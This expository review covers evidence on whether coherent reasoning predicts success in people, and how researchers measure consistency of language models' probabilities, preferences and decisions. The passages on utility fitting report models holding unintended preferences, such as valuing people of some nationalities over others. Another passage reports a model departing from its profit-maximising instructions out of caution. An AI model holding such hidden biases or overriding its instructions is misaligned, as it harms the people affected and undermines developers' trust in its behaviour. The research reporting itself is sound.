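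The more competent half did better on 33 of the 41 outcomes. Credit card debt was an exception, perhaps because banks lend more to people with good incomes. Each standard deviation of extra competence was associated with 0.26 standard deviations fewer bad outcomes. Adjusting for age and socio-economic status lowers this to 0.15, which is enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 44th percentile for bad outcomes.

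The adjustment barely changes the relationship for some outcomes and almost removes it for others. Each additional standard deviation of competence is associated with 75% lower odds of eviction before the adjustment and 72% lower odds after it. For bankruptcy, the odds are 45% lower before the adjustment and 8% lower after it. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also reported in 2007 that competence still predicted outcomes when they controlled for cognitive ability.

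It is hard to know how much of the remaining 0.15 is due to competence. Poverty can produce bad outcomes even in people who decide well, because it exposes them to harder choices and leaves them less able to limit the damage. The researchers measured status only by the kind of organisation through which they recruited each person. This measure is crude, so the figure probably still includes some of the effect of poverty. But bad decisions can also make people poor, in which case adjusting for status removes part of the effect of competence. All the outcomes are also self-reported.

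### Consistent choice and household wealth

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used a purer measure of coherence. Their experiment covered 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, and the computer then randomly chose which account would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round.

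Suppose that in one round a red token costs as much as two blue ones, and a participant who can afford 100 blue tokens buys 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the prices are reversed, and the same person buys 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, the combination bought in the other round would have cost only 80% of the budget. No utility function that values more tokens above fewer can fit both choices. Both budgets would have to shrink by 20% before the conflict disappeared, so this pair of choices scores 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency. The participant also wasted money, because both colours are equally likely to pay out and swapping them would have given the same chances with a fifth of the budget left over.

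Choi and colleagues found that people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth. The 2011 version of the study compared people with the same current income, education and family structure, and the difference in wealth changed little when the researchers also accounted for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

This is the best evidence that coherence itself is associated with success, because the score depends only on whether a person's choices fit together. But none of those controls directly tests intelligence. Someone who concentrates on a dull task on a screen may also be careful with bills and pensions, in which case attentiveness would explain both the score and the wealth. Wealthier people may also have had more practice at dividing money. Nor does a perfect score prove good judgement, since a participant who always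 puts everything into the blue account scores 1, even though this takes a large risk for no higher average return whenever blue tokens are not the cheaper colour.

### Rationality and intelligence

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that rationality and intelligence are different. His 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* describes intelligent people who hold poorly supported beliefs or act against their own goals. In 2008 he and Richard West reported that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, were about as prone as others to several standard biases. For instance, when each student saw only one version of a problem, its wording swayed higher scorers as much as others. Ability helps more when the task makes it obvious that a rule is needed, because the student then only has to apply it.

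However, rationality and intelligence overlap a good deal. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a full test of rational thinking in 2016, and its total score had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. This means that about half of the variation in rationality scores is associated with cognitive ability, and some of the rest is measurement error. *Decision-making competence*, a review of research on the Pittsburgh tasks and others like them, suggests that motivation, experience and emotional control account for some of the differences between people that intelligence does not explain. If so, part of the benefit people get from being more rational comes from traits such as patience and steady effort, which a computer has no obvious need for.

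### Training forecasters

Experiments can separate the effect of rationality from the effect of being clever or careful, because the researcher decides who receives training in rationality. The best-known were part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to groups with or without probability training, and had some work alone and others in teams.

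The training encouraged forecasters to use reference classes, which means starting from how often similar events have happened, the step the factory agent skips when it ignores the base rate. It also warned them about common biases and taught rules of thumb, such as averaging several estimates of the same thing. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments. If untrained forecasters scored 0.20, trained ones would score between about 0.178 and 0.188.

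The training improved forecasts of real events, since those events determined the scores. But it did more than make forecasters coherent. Later versions included advice on politics, and using a reference class adds new facts as well as a better way to combine known ones. Ville Satopää and colleagues analysed the tournament data in 2021 and found that less random variation in the forecasts contributed consistently to the gains from training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters. Statistical models of experts' judgments also benefit from reducing random variation.

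*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, as did training. The volunteers were already more intelligent and better informed than the general public, so they had plenty of knowledge that training could help them organise.

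Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a more general kind of training in 2015. Participants played a computer game or watched a video about particular biases, such as looking only for evidence that supports one's first idea. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at first, and its effect lasted equally well. But the researchers measured success with more questions about the same biases, so the study shows that people became less biased but not whether they benefited from it.

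In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave the game to 290 graduate students who also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the two were connected, and the timetable determined whether they played the game before or after the case. Students who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted their first impression. Because the students had no reminder to watch for bias, this is a stronger test than a questionnaire. However, it is still a classroom case with an answer known in advance, and the game targets one way of gathering evidence badly rather than incoherence in general.

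### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

If coherent people tend to be accurate, someone pooling forecasts could give coherent people's forecasts more weight before knowing who is right. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tried this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) and reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

The method needs each person to answer related questions. Suppose Ann gives a 70% chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, 30% that Buzz Aldrin was, and 80% that it was one of the two. Since they cannot both have been first, the last figure should be the sum of the others, and Ann is 20 points out. The nearest coherent answers are about 63%, 23% and 87%. Bob says 95%, 5% and 100%, which is coherent already. One common formula sets each person's weight as follows:

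weight = exp(−β × distance to the nearest coherent answers)

Ann's distance is 0.115, so with β at 10, her weight is about 0.32, while Bob's is 1. A plain average of their corrected answers gives Armstrong 79%, and the weighted average gives him 87%.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, tested many versions of the method on two existing data sets. In the first, 58 students had answered general-knowledge questions like these on 60 topics. Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4%, compared with weighting the same corrected answers equally. In the second, 2,858 people had worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics supplied by the experimenters, and weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%. These figures come from the best of many combinations of formula and group size, so someone choosing a version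 in advance should expect a smaller reduction. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also found a significant improvement from weighting, using nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election.

Collins and colleagues give two reasons why the method works. In the turtle task, applying Bayes' rule correctly produces the right answer, so coherence causes accuracy. In the general-knowledge task, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the answer. A person who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if they have never heard of the laws of probability.

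Consistent answers were a better sign of knowledge when related questions were far apart. Students who answered related questions one after another could make the numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon. When about 60 other questions came in between, few could remember their earlier answers, and most of those whose answers still added up knew the facts. Weighting improved the results more when the related questions were spaced out, although the questions were the same.

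Coherence can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. The weighting formula gave them as much weight as people who had solved the problem. With the harshest weighting, pools of 100 people did slightly worse than pools of 25 because they were more likely to include one of the four.

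Coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answers by coherence on the other 59 topics, the gain in accuracy on general knowledge was tiny, and it was almost zero when students had answered related questions together. Such weighting still helped in the turtle task, where every question calls for the same skill. These results count against treating coherence as a general trait that makes a person accurate about everything. Evidence on superforecasters, the top 2% in the IARPA tournament, fits a weaker version of that idea. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that superforecasters tied with or beat other people on tests of coherence. However, people who excel at forecasting are likely to be good at many tests.

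### The dispute over the cost of incoherence

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that psychologists have assumed, without checking, that inconsistency harms people. They searched the research literature and found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which showed anyone being repeatedly exploited through cyclic preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, four tested whether the reversals left people worse off.

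A preference reversal occurs when someone prefers lottery A to lottery B but puts a higher price on B, say $5 against $3 for A. A trader can sell this person B for $5, exchange it for A, which they prefer, and buy A back for $3, leaving them with no lottery and $2 less than they started with. In four experiments, people who faced such a trader soon changed their behaviour. In one, reversals fell from 33% of choices to below 5% after nine rounds of trading. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades.

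Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought that one deserved a closer look. It was a study in which people placed bets that broke the laws of probability. Arkes and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure, or they may have looked for it, found none and failed to get the result published.

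Some evidence goes against a link between rationality and better results. Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They found no correlation between how well a person's estimates obeyed Bayes' rule and how well they matched the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. With 125 people, however, a result of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17 in either direction. Berg and colleagues also found that the men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken it, so the study cannot show whether inconsistent beliefs lead to worse decisions.

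In an experiment with more than 800 people, Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson found in 2011 that those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who obeyed them, even after adjusting for attitudes to risk. That adjustment weakens the objection that cautious, consistent people may accept lower earnings on purpose.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that successful behaviour can require inconsistency. Alasdair Houston and colleagues showed in 2007 that an animal choosing where to feed in winter, at risk of both starving and being eaten, may survive best by preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. They found this pattern by calculating which choices maximise the animal's chance of survival, which is the same as maximising expected utility when survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The preferences form a cycle because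 choosing A when the alternative is C leads to a different future from choosing A when the alternative is B. The example is a good reason not to call an animal irrational on the basis of three choices, but it is not an argument against designing a machine to maximise expected utility.

Several findings count in favour of coherence. Arkes and colleagues searched for terms such as "money pump" and "preference reversal", but not "revealed preference", the name under which economists study consistent choice. Choi and colleagues work in that field, and the link they found between consistency and wealth is the kind of evidence the critics wanted, though it does not prove that inconsistency makes people poorer. Collins and colleagues say that the early studies which found no correlation between coherence and accuracy were too small to detect one. Those studies also let opposite errors cancel in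 the measure of coherence but not in the measure of accuracy, which would hide a relationship.

In one of the critics' own examples, framing does harm. In a study of two realistic rape cases, 27 legal professionals and 127 law students read DNA evidence either as conditional probabilities or as logically equivalent counts of people, such as how many in 100,000 would match by chance. With probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% and 33% with counts. The way an expert expressed a number would therefore have changed the verdict for some defendants. Counts also raised the share of correct estimates from 13% to 68% among professionals and from 1% to 44% among students.

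Critics can cite the trading experiments as evidence that incoherence does little lasting damage because people learn, while defenders can answer that people learned because incoherence was costing them money. Both readings fit the earlier prediction that competition removes inconsistencies in situations that come up often and leaves them elsewhere. The accuracy theorem also suggests that the direct loss from incoherence may be small, as with the forecaster whose probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 lose only 0.02. The studies are therefore compatible with the theorems, but they give little support to the idea that removing incoherence alone would greatly improve a person's results.

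### From people to machines

The studies measure differences within the limited range found among people, so the Dutch result does not imply that a perfectly consistent machine would become enormously wealthy. The consistency score has a maximum of 1, which a one-line program reaches by always choosing the blue account. The same applies to a program that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question.

Consistency is a useful sign of other abilities in people because it takes attention, memory and some understanding, which help with almost everything else. A machine with consistency built in directly may have none of the abilities that consistency indicates in a person. The general-knowledge experiment shows this on a small scale, since coherence was a weaker sign of knowledge once students could achieve it by simple arithmetic. Training a machine to make its answers agree could weaken the sign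 in the same way.

Machines avoid one of the obstacles that Arkes and colleagues describe. They imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, who would have to compare about 4.5 million pairs of beliefs to find contradictions. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, though they put it at over six years. A computer could make that many simple comparisons in about a second. Checking whether all 3,000 beliefs are consistent as a set remains hard even for a computer, but a computer can do far more checking than a person can.

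The training experiments are better evidence about machines than the correlations, because they changed how people reasoned and then measured the results. They suggest looking for gains where a system has relevant knowledge but uses it badly, as the forecasters did before they learned to start from base rates. Less than an hour of instruction improved their forecasts by 6% to 11%. A comparable experiment on a machine would change how consistently it reasons while keeping its information the same, then score its answers against what happens.

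## Measurements of consistency in language models' beliefs and preferences

Researchers have to judge a language model's coherence from its answers, because it has no stored table of beliefs or utilities they can read. They ask the model many related questions, usually in separate conversations, and check whether a single set of probabilities or a single utility function could account for all the answers. To measure accuracy, they must also score the answers against what happened.

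### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's Dutch book theorem to measure the consistency of models' probability estimates. They showed each model an unnamed stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The four basic ranges were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1". Each question went to a fresh session, as if it came from a different user.

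A computer then plays the bookmaker and looks for the bets that earn the most in the worst case:

guaranteed profit = max over bets of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise. Total stakes must be limited because doubling every bet would double the profit. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The answer is 0 if the probabilities are coherent and positive otherwise.

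In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The bookmaker keeps the difference of 0.0111 whatever the return is, because a return between −1 and 1 means collecting a third and paying out a third, and no ticket pays on a return outside that range.

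The same number is the size of the correction the forecasts need. Raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them agree, and no set of smaller changes would. Adding questions can raise the score but never lower it, so scores are comparable only for the same set of questions.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (pairs of a stock and a date) from late 2025. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. The average guaranteed profit from betting against it was 0.0021 per unit staked, and the profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994, about a hundred times as much. On average, making its forecasts coherent would require moving at least one of its probabilities by about 20 percentage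 points.

The 15 models included newer and generally more capable ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so coherence does not always rise with each generation. But the comparison may favour some models, because each ran with its provider's default reasoning setting.

### Coherence and accuracy across models

The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.1966 and 0.2157, because single-day stock returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who used the same bell curve for every stock would score about 0.205 if returns followed that curve. Still, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

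Some of this relationship follows from the accuracy theorem. If making 14 probabilities coherent requires moving one of them by 0.2, doing so lowers their average squared error by at least 0.2² / 14, or about 0.003, whatever the market does. This is a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation guarantees almost no improvement.

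The rest of the correlation may come from general ability. A model that misreads a list of 60 returns will probably be inconsistent and inaccurate. Several models were also trained on data that extended past the test period. A model that had memorised the returns would make perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent forecasts without any forecasting skill. The correlation therefore does not show how much accuracy a developer would gain by improving coherence alone.

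### Irrelevant remarks and related questions

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. In one test they added a note from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but whose "gut says the probability is around 70%". In others, the note said that the user felt optimistic about the stock, had a phone battery at 70%, or had drunk coffee that morning. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, especially the ones about the user's gut feeling and optimism. Irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

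The gut-feeling note probably has this effect because it pulls every answer towards 70%. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 0.30 and its opposite 0.70. If the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70, they become 0.34 and 0.70. A bookmaker who bets equally against both is sure to gain 0.02 per unit staked, about ten times the model's usual figure.

Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it much more. A headline may justify changing every probability, but a coherent forecaster's new probabilities must still be consistent with one another. Giving the model a count of past returns in each range improved coherence, but telling it to count them itself and then use its judgement reduced coherence.

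Incoherence also increased when questions linked two stocks or several days, partly because extra questions give the bookmaker more opportunities to profit. However, it also rose when the number of questions stayed the same and only the connections between them became closer. The measure can be calculated without knowing outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit for those returns was 0.007 to 0.008, over three times the figure for the next day.

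Incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single prompt. Like the students in the general-knowledge experiment, the model can give consistent probabilities when it answers the questions together, but its probabilities vary between conversations.

Most of the inconsistency was systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the five answers helped only a little. Averaging worked better for Goldberg's psychologists because their quirks differed, whereas the model's repeated answers mostly shared the same quirk. These prompt experiments cover one model and one subject, so results may differ for other models or subjects.

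### Whether models update as Bayesians

A Bayesian's expected posterior must equal its prior, and a sequence of beliefs with this property is called a *martingale*. An agent that expects the next piece of evidence to raise its probability for a claim should therefore raise that probability now.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes, tested whether the predictions that language models make from examples in their prompts meet this condition. The models tested violated it, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires.

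*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the test to reasoning in words. Researchers record the probability a model states at first and the one it states after it has reasoned or read evidence, and then fit a straight line through many cases:

posterior − prior = intercept + slope × prior

The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a model's estimate from its first estimate. A Bayesian would score 0. If the slope is 0.2 and the intercept is −0.1, a first estimate of 0.8 rises to 0.86 on average, and a first estimate of 0.2 falls to 0.14. Such a model tends to become surer of its initial view, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They found positive slopes in many models, on tasks that included forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

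A positive slope can come from overly cautious first estimates rather than from errors in the reasoning that follows. If events that a model puts at 0.8 happen 86% of the time, raising its estimate from 0.8 to 0.86 makes it more accurate. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee good updating, because a model that ignores all evidence never changes its probabilities and so also scores 0.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

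To measure preferences, researchers usually make a model choose between two outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and look for utilities that explain the choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

P(choose x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. If the mean utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 92% of the time. If the model's choices often formed cycles, no set of utilities would fit them well.

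Mazeika and colleagues reported that utility functions fit the preferences of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. Some of the fitted utilities reflected preferences that no developer had intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities more than others.

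In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurement on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were public policies and lives saved among followers of various religions, people of various countries and animals of various species. For each model and topic, they fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and topic.

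This is strong evidence of a stable ranking, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require more than a ranking. Many of the choices may have been easy to predict, because three of the four subjects involve numbers of lives, and a model that prefers saving more lives will often choose predictably. Accuracy was lowest for policies, at 92.1%. The method also partly builds in completeness, because a model that must choose one of two outcomes cannot report a preferential gap. Choices between outcomes that are certain do not test independence, which is an axiom about lotteries.

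### The gap between utilities and behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model does better work for an outcome that it ranks highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises.

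| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided pairs won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome named | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising a model an outcome it preferred made no clear difference to its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas asking for effort improved the work in 25. Models did no better with 1,000 lives to be saved than with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman call this a *utility–behaviour gap*, meaning that a model's direct choices fit a utility function, but the outcomes it chooses do not act as incentives on other tasks.

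If better writing took effort, an expected-utility agent with the fitted utilities would, unlike the models, try harder for a more valuable prize. No such difference could appear if the entries were already as good as the model could make them, but appeals for effort improved them. The models still differed from such an agent when they were allowed to reason before writing an essay.

The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, or as irrelevant to writing a good essay. Harmful consequences did make the writing worse, so the models did not ignore consequences altogether. However, developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the decline could be a learned reaction to certain topics, without any weighing of utilities.

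The gap also does not appear in all behaviour. In another 2026 study, Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, but their result shows that a model whose answers to one kind of question fit a utility function well may not act as an expected-utility agent elsewhere.

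### From stated beliefs to decisions

The link between beliefs and decisions is closer, at least in capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three fields. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher result. For each case, the models answered 16 separate questions, some asking for a probability and some for a decision.

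Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance would give 50%. A model's single stated probability supplied over 90% of this predictive power in the best cases. Weaker models were much less predictable.

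The formula has a separate α and β for each question, so a model could score well while consistently acting at the wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder checked for this by wording the same decision in three ways. In one version, they told the model to act if the probability was above one third. In another, they told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in the third, that acting was a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. An agent that maximises expected points or minimises expected loss should act above one third in all three versions. Weaker models often acted on the bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest model acted near the correct threshold in every version.

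A model's beliefs can also differ between conversations. When Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models later stated depended on which reasoning came first. "The model's belief" is therefore sometimes an average of different probabilities from different conversations.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) used a stricter test. If a stated probability includes all the model's information about an outcome, knowing its decision as well should not improve a prediction of that outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 200 factory machines a 30% chance of a fault but repairs only 100 of them. If 45 of the repaired machines and 15 of the others had faults, the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its decisions reflect information that the probabilities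 leave out.

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. Because the test assumes almost nothing about the model's utilities, an unusual preference about diagnoses can't explain the failures. But the stated probabilities often omitted only a little of the model's knowledge. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others, and the reduction was clearly above zero in only half of the combinations.

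They also checked whether the risk a model stated for a patient equalled the weighted average of the risks it stated given each possible value of some further fact, as coherence requires. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical program trained on the correct probabilities. The models whose beliefs and decisions agreed best did not reliably do best on this test, so a developer cannot assume that improving one kind of consistency will also improve the other.

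### Rational choices from overconfident estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models decide sensibly when money depends on their estimates of their own ability. They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, to write a short program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model saw the results of its earlier ones, stated its chance of success, and decided whether to accept. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

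The decisions fitted the models' own estimates well. At each level of earnings, a model usually accepted contracts above some stated chance of success and declined those below it. From these thresholds, Barkan and colleagues worked out a utility function for money. At the threshold p, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining when it has w dollars:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

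If the threshold is 0.7 when the model has no money, and the utility of gaining $1 is 1, then the utility of losing $1 is −2.33. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, given the estimates. The evidence is that the models used thresholds consistently. That every fitted utility function rises with money is not further evidence, because the formula produces a rising function from any thresholds between 0 and 1. A model that accepts almost every contract also fits a threshold rule almost automatically.

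The estimates themselves were poor. Every model was overconfident and remained so after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts. Its profits rose mainly because of this caution, as it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

Sonnet's caution conflicted with its instructions to maximise profit. An agent following them exactly would accept any contract with a stated chance of success above 50%. Since Sonnet's stated chances were too high, that agent would have accepted more contracts it was going to fail. Sonnet's departure from the ideal therefore partly made up for its overconfidence, as with the owner whose machine had the wrong figure for a fault.

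In another experiment, models estimated their chance of success after each step of longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### Comparisons with people

In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave a standard test of rational choice, using budget problems like those in the Dutch household study, to human volunteers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The model's choices were more consistent than the volunteers' when the problems described prices in a familiar way, but its consistency fell when the wording was less usual.

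People do better on other tests. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that several models had stronger biases than people did in moral dilemmas. The models were more inclined to prefer doing nothing over acting, and some changed their recommendation when asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the axioms of expected-utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered at once. The researchers then studied Qwen3-4B, a small model, on problems that psychologists have long given to people.

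| Problem | People, typically | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the odds in a gamble | Distort stated probabilities | Uses them almost exactly as stated |
| Even chance of a gain or a loss | Count losses more heavily than equal gains | Little sign of this |
| Known odds or unknown odds | Often prefer known odds | Strongly prefers known odds |
| Pricing an object | Ask more to sell it than they would pay for it | Asks less to sell it than it would pay for it |
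| Waiting for a larger sum | Want more for a longer wait | Accepts less for a longer wait |

When it used reasoning, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by expected value. This behavior is closer to Schneider's narrow *Homo economicus* than to the rational agent model, which allows an agent to avoid risk.

The reversed pricing is a more serious fault than the human pattern. People who would pay $4 for a mug but want $6 to part with it miss some worthwhile trades. An agent that would pay $6 and then sell for $4 loses $2 every time a trader sells it the mug and buys it back. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model sets generous prices because it has learned to be helpful. If so, its training introduced the weakness.

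The preference for known odds is harder to interpret because both options in the experiment had the same expected value if the unknown odds were treated as even. An agent that chooses the known odds may just be breaking a tie. It is incoherent if it strictly prefers the known odds whichever side of the unknown bet it is offered, because the probabilities it gives the two sides then add up to less than 1.

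The odd results about waiting may reflect the small model's size, since the larger Qwen3-8B usually required a larger reward for a longer wait, as people do. But reasoning did not make the small model's choices robust. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to feel mild fear, it always chose the sure sum, even when the gamble was worth far more, whereas fear usually has a weaker effect on people.

Across the other studies, reasoning helps with some kinds of consistency but not others. GPT-5's decisions contained slightly less unstated knowledge at the high reasoning setting than at the minimal one, improving predictions by an average of 4.9% compared with 6.2%, but the margins of error overlap widely. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment on longer programming tasks, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did. Written reasoning makes careful arithmetic easier,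 which can be enough to obey the axioms in a short gamble, but a model needs other evidence to estimate its own ability.

### Errors on harder tasks

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) considers what happens when the same model attempts the same task repeatedly. It takes its name from a suggestion that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made in 2023, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less as if they had a single goal. The study splits a model's error into two parts:

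error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 and a model that answers 8 and 12 equally often both have a mean squared error of 4, but the first model's error comes entirely from bias and the second's entirely from variance. The study defines *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

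Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the Dutch book sense. GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly the same answers about stocks every time, so variance was low, but those answers contradicted one another. Conversely, a model whose answers vary widely between attempts may give consistent numbers within each attempt.

The researchers found that the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, even among tasks of similar difficulty. Larger models tended to fail more consistently than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their failures were often at least as erratic. In an artificial task that the researchers fully controlled, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

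Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic, if bias falls faster than variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so that variance makes up 25% of its error. If a larger model reduces both to 0.05, the share rises to 50%, although variance has halved and total error has fallen by three quarters. A larger model can therefore be both more accurate and more incoherent by this measure.

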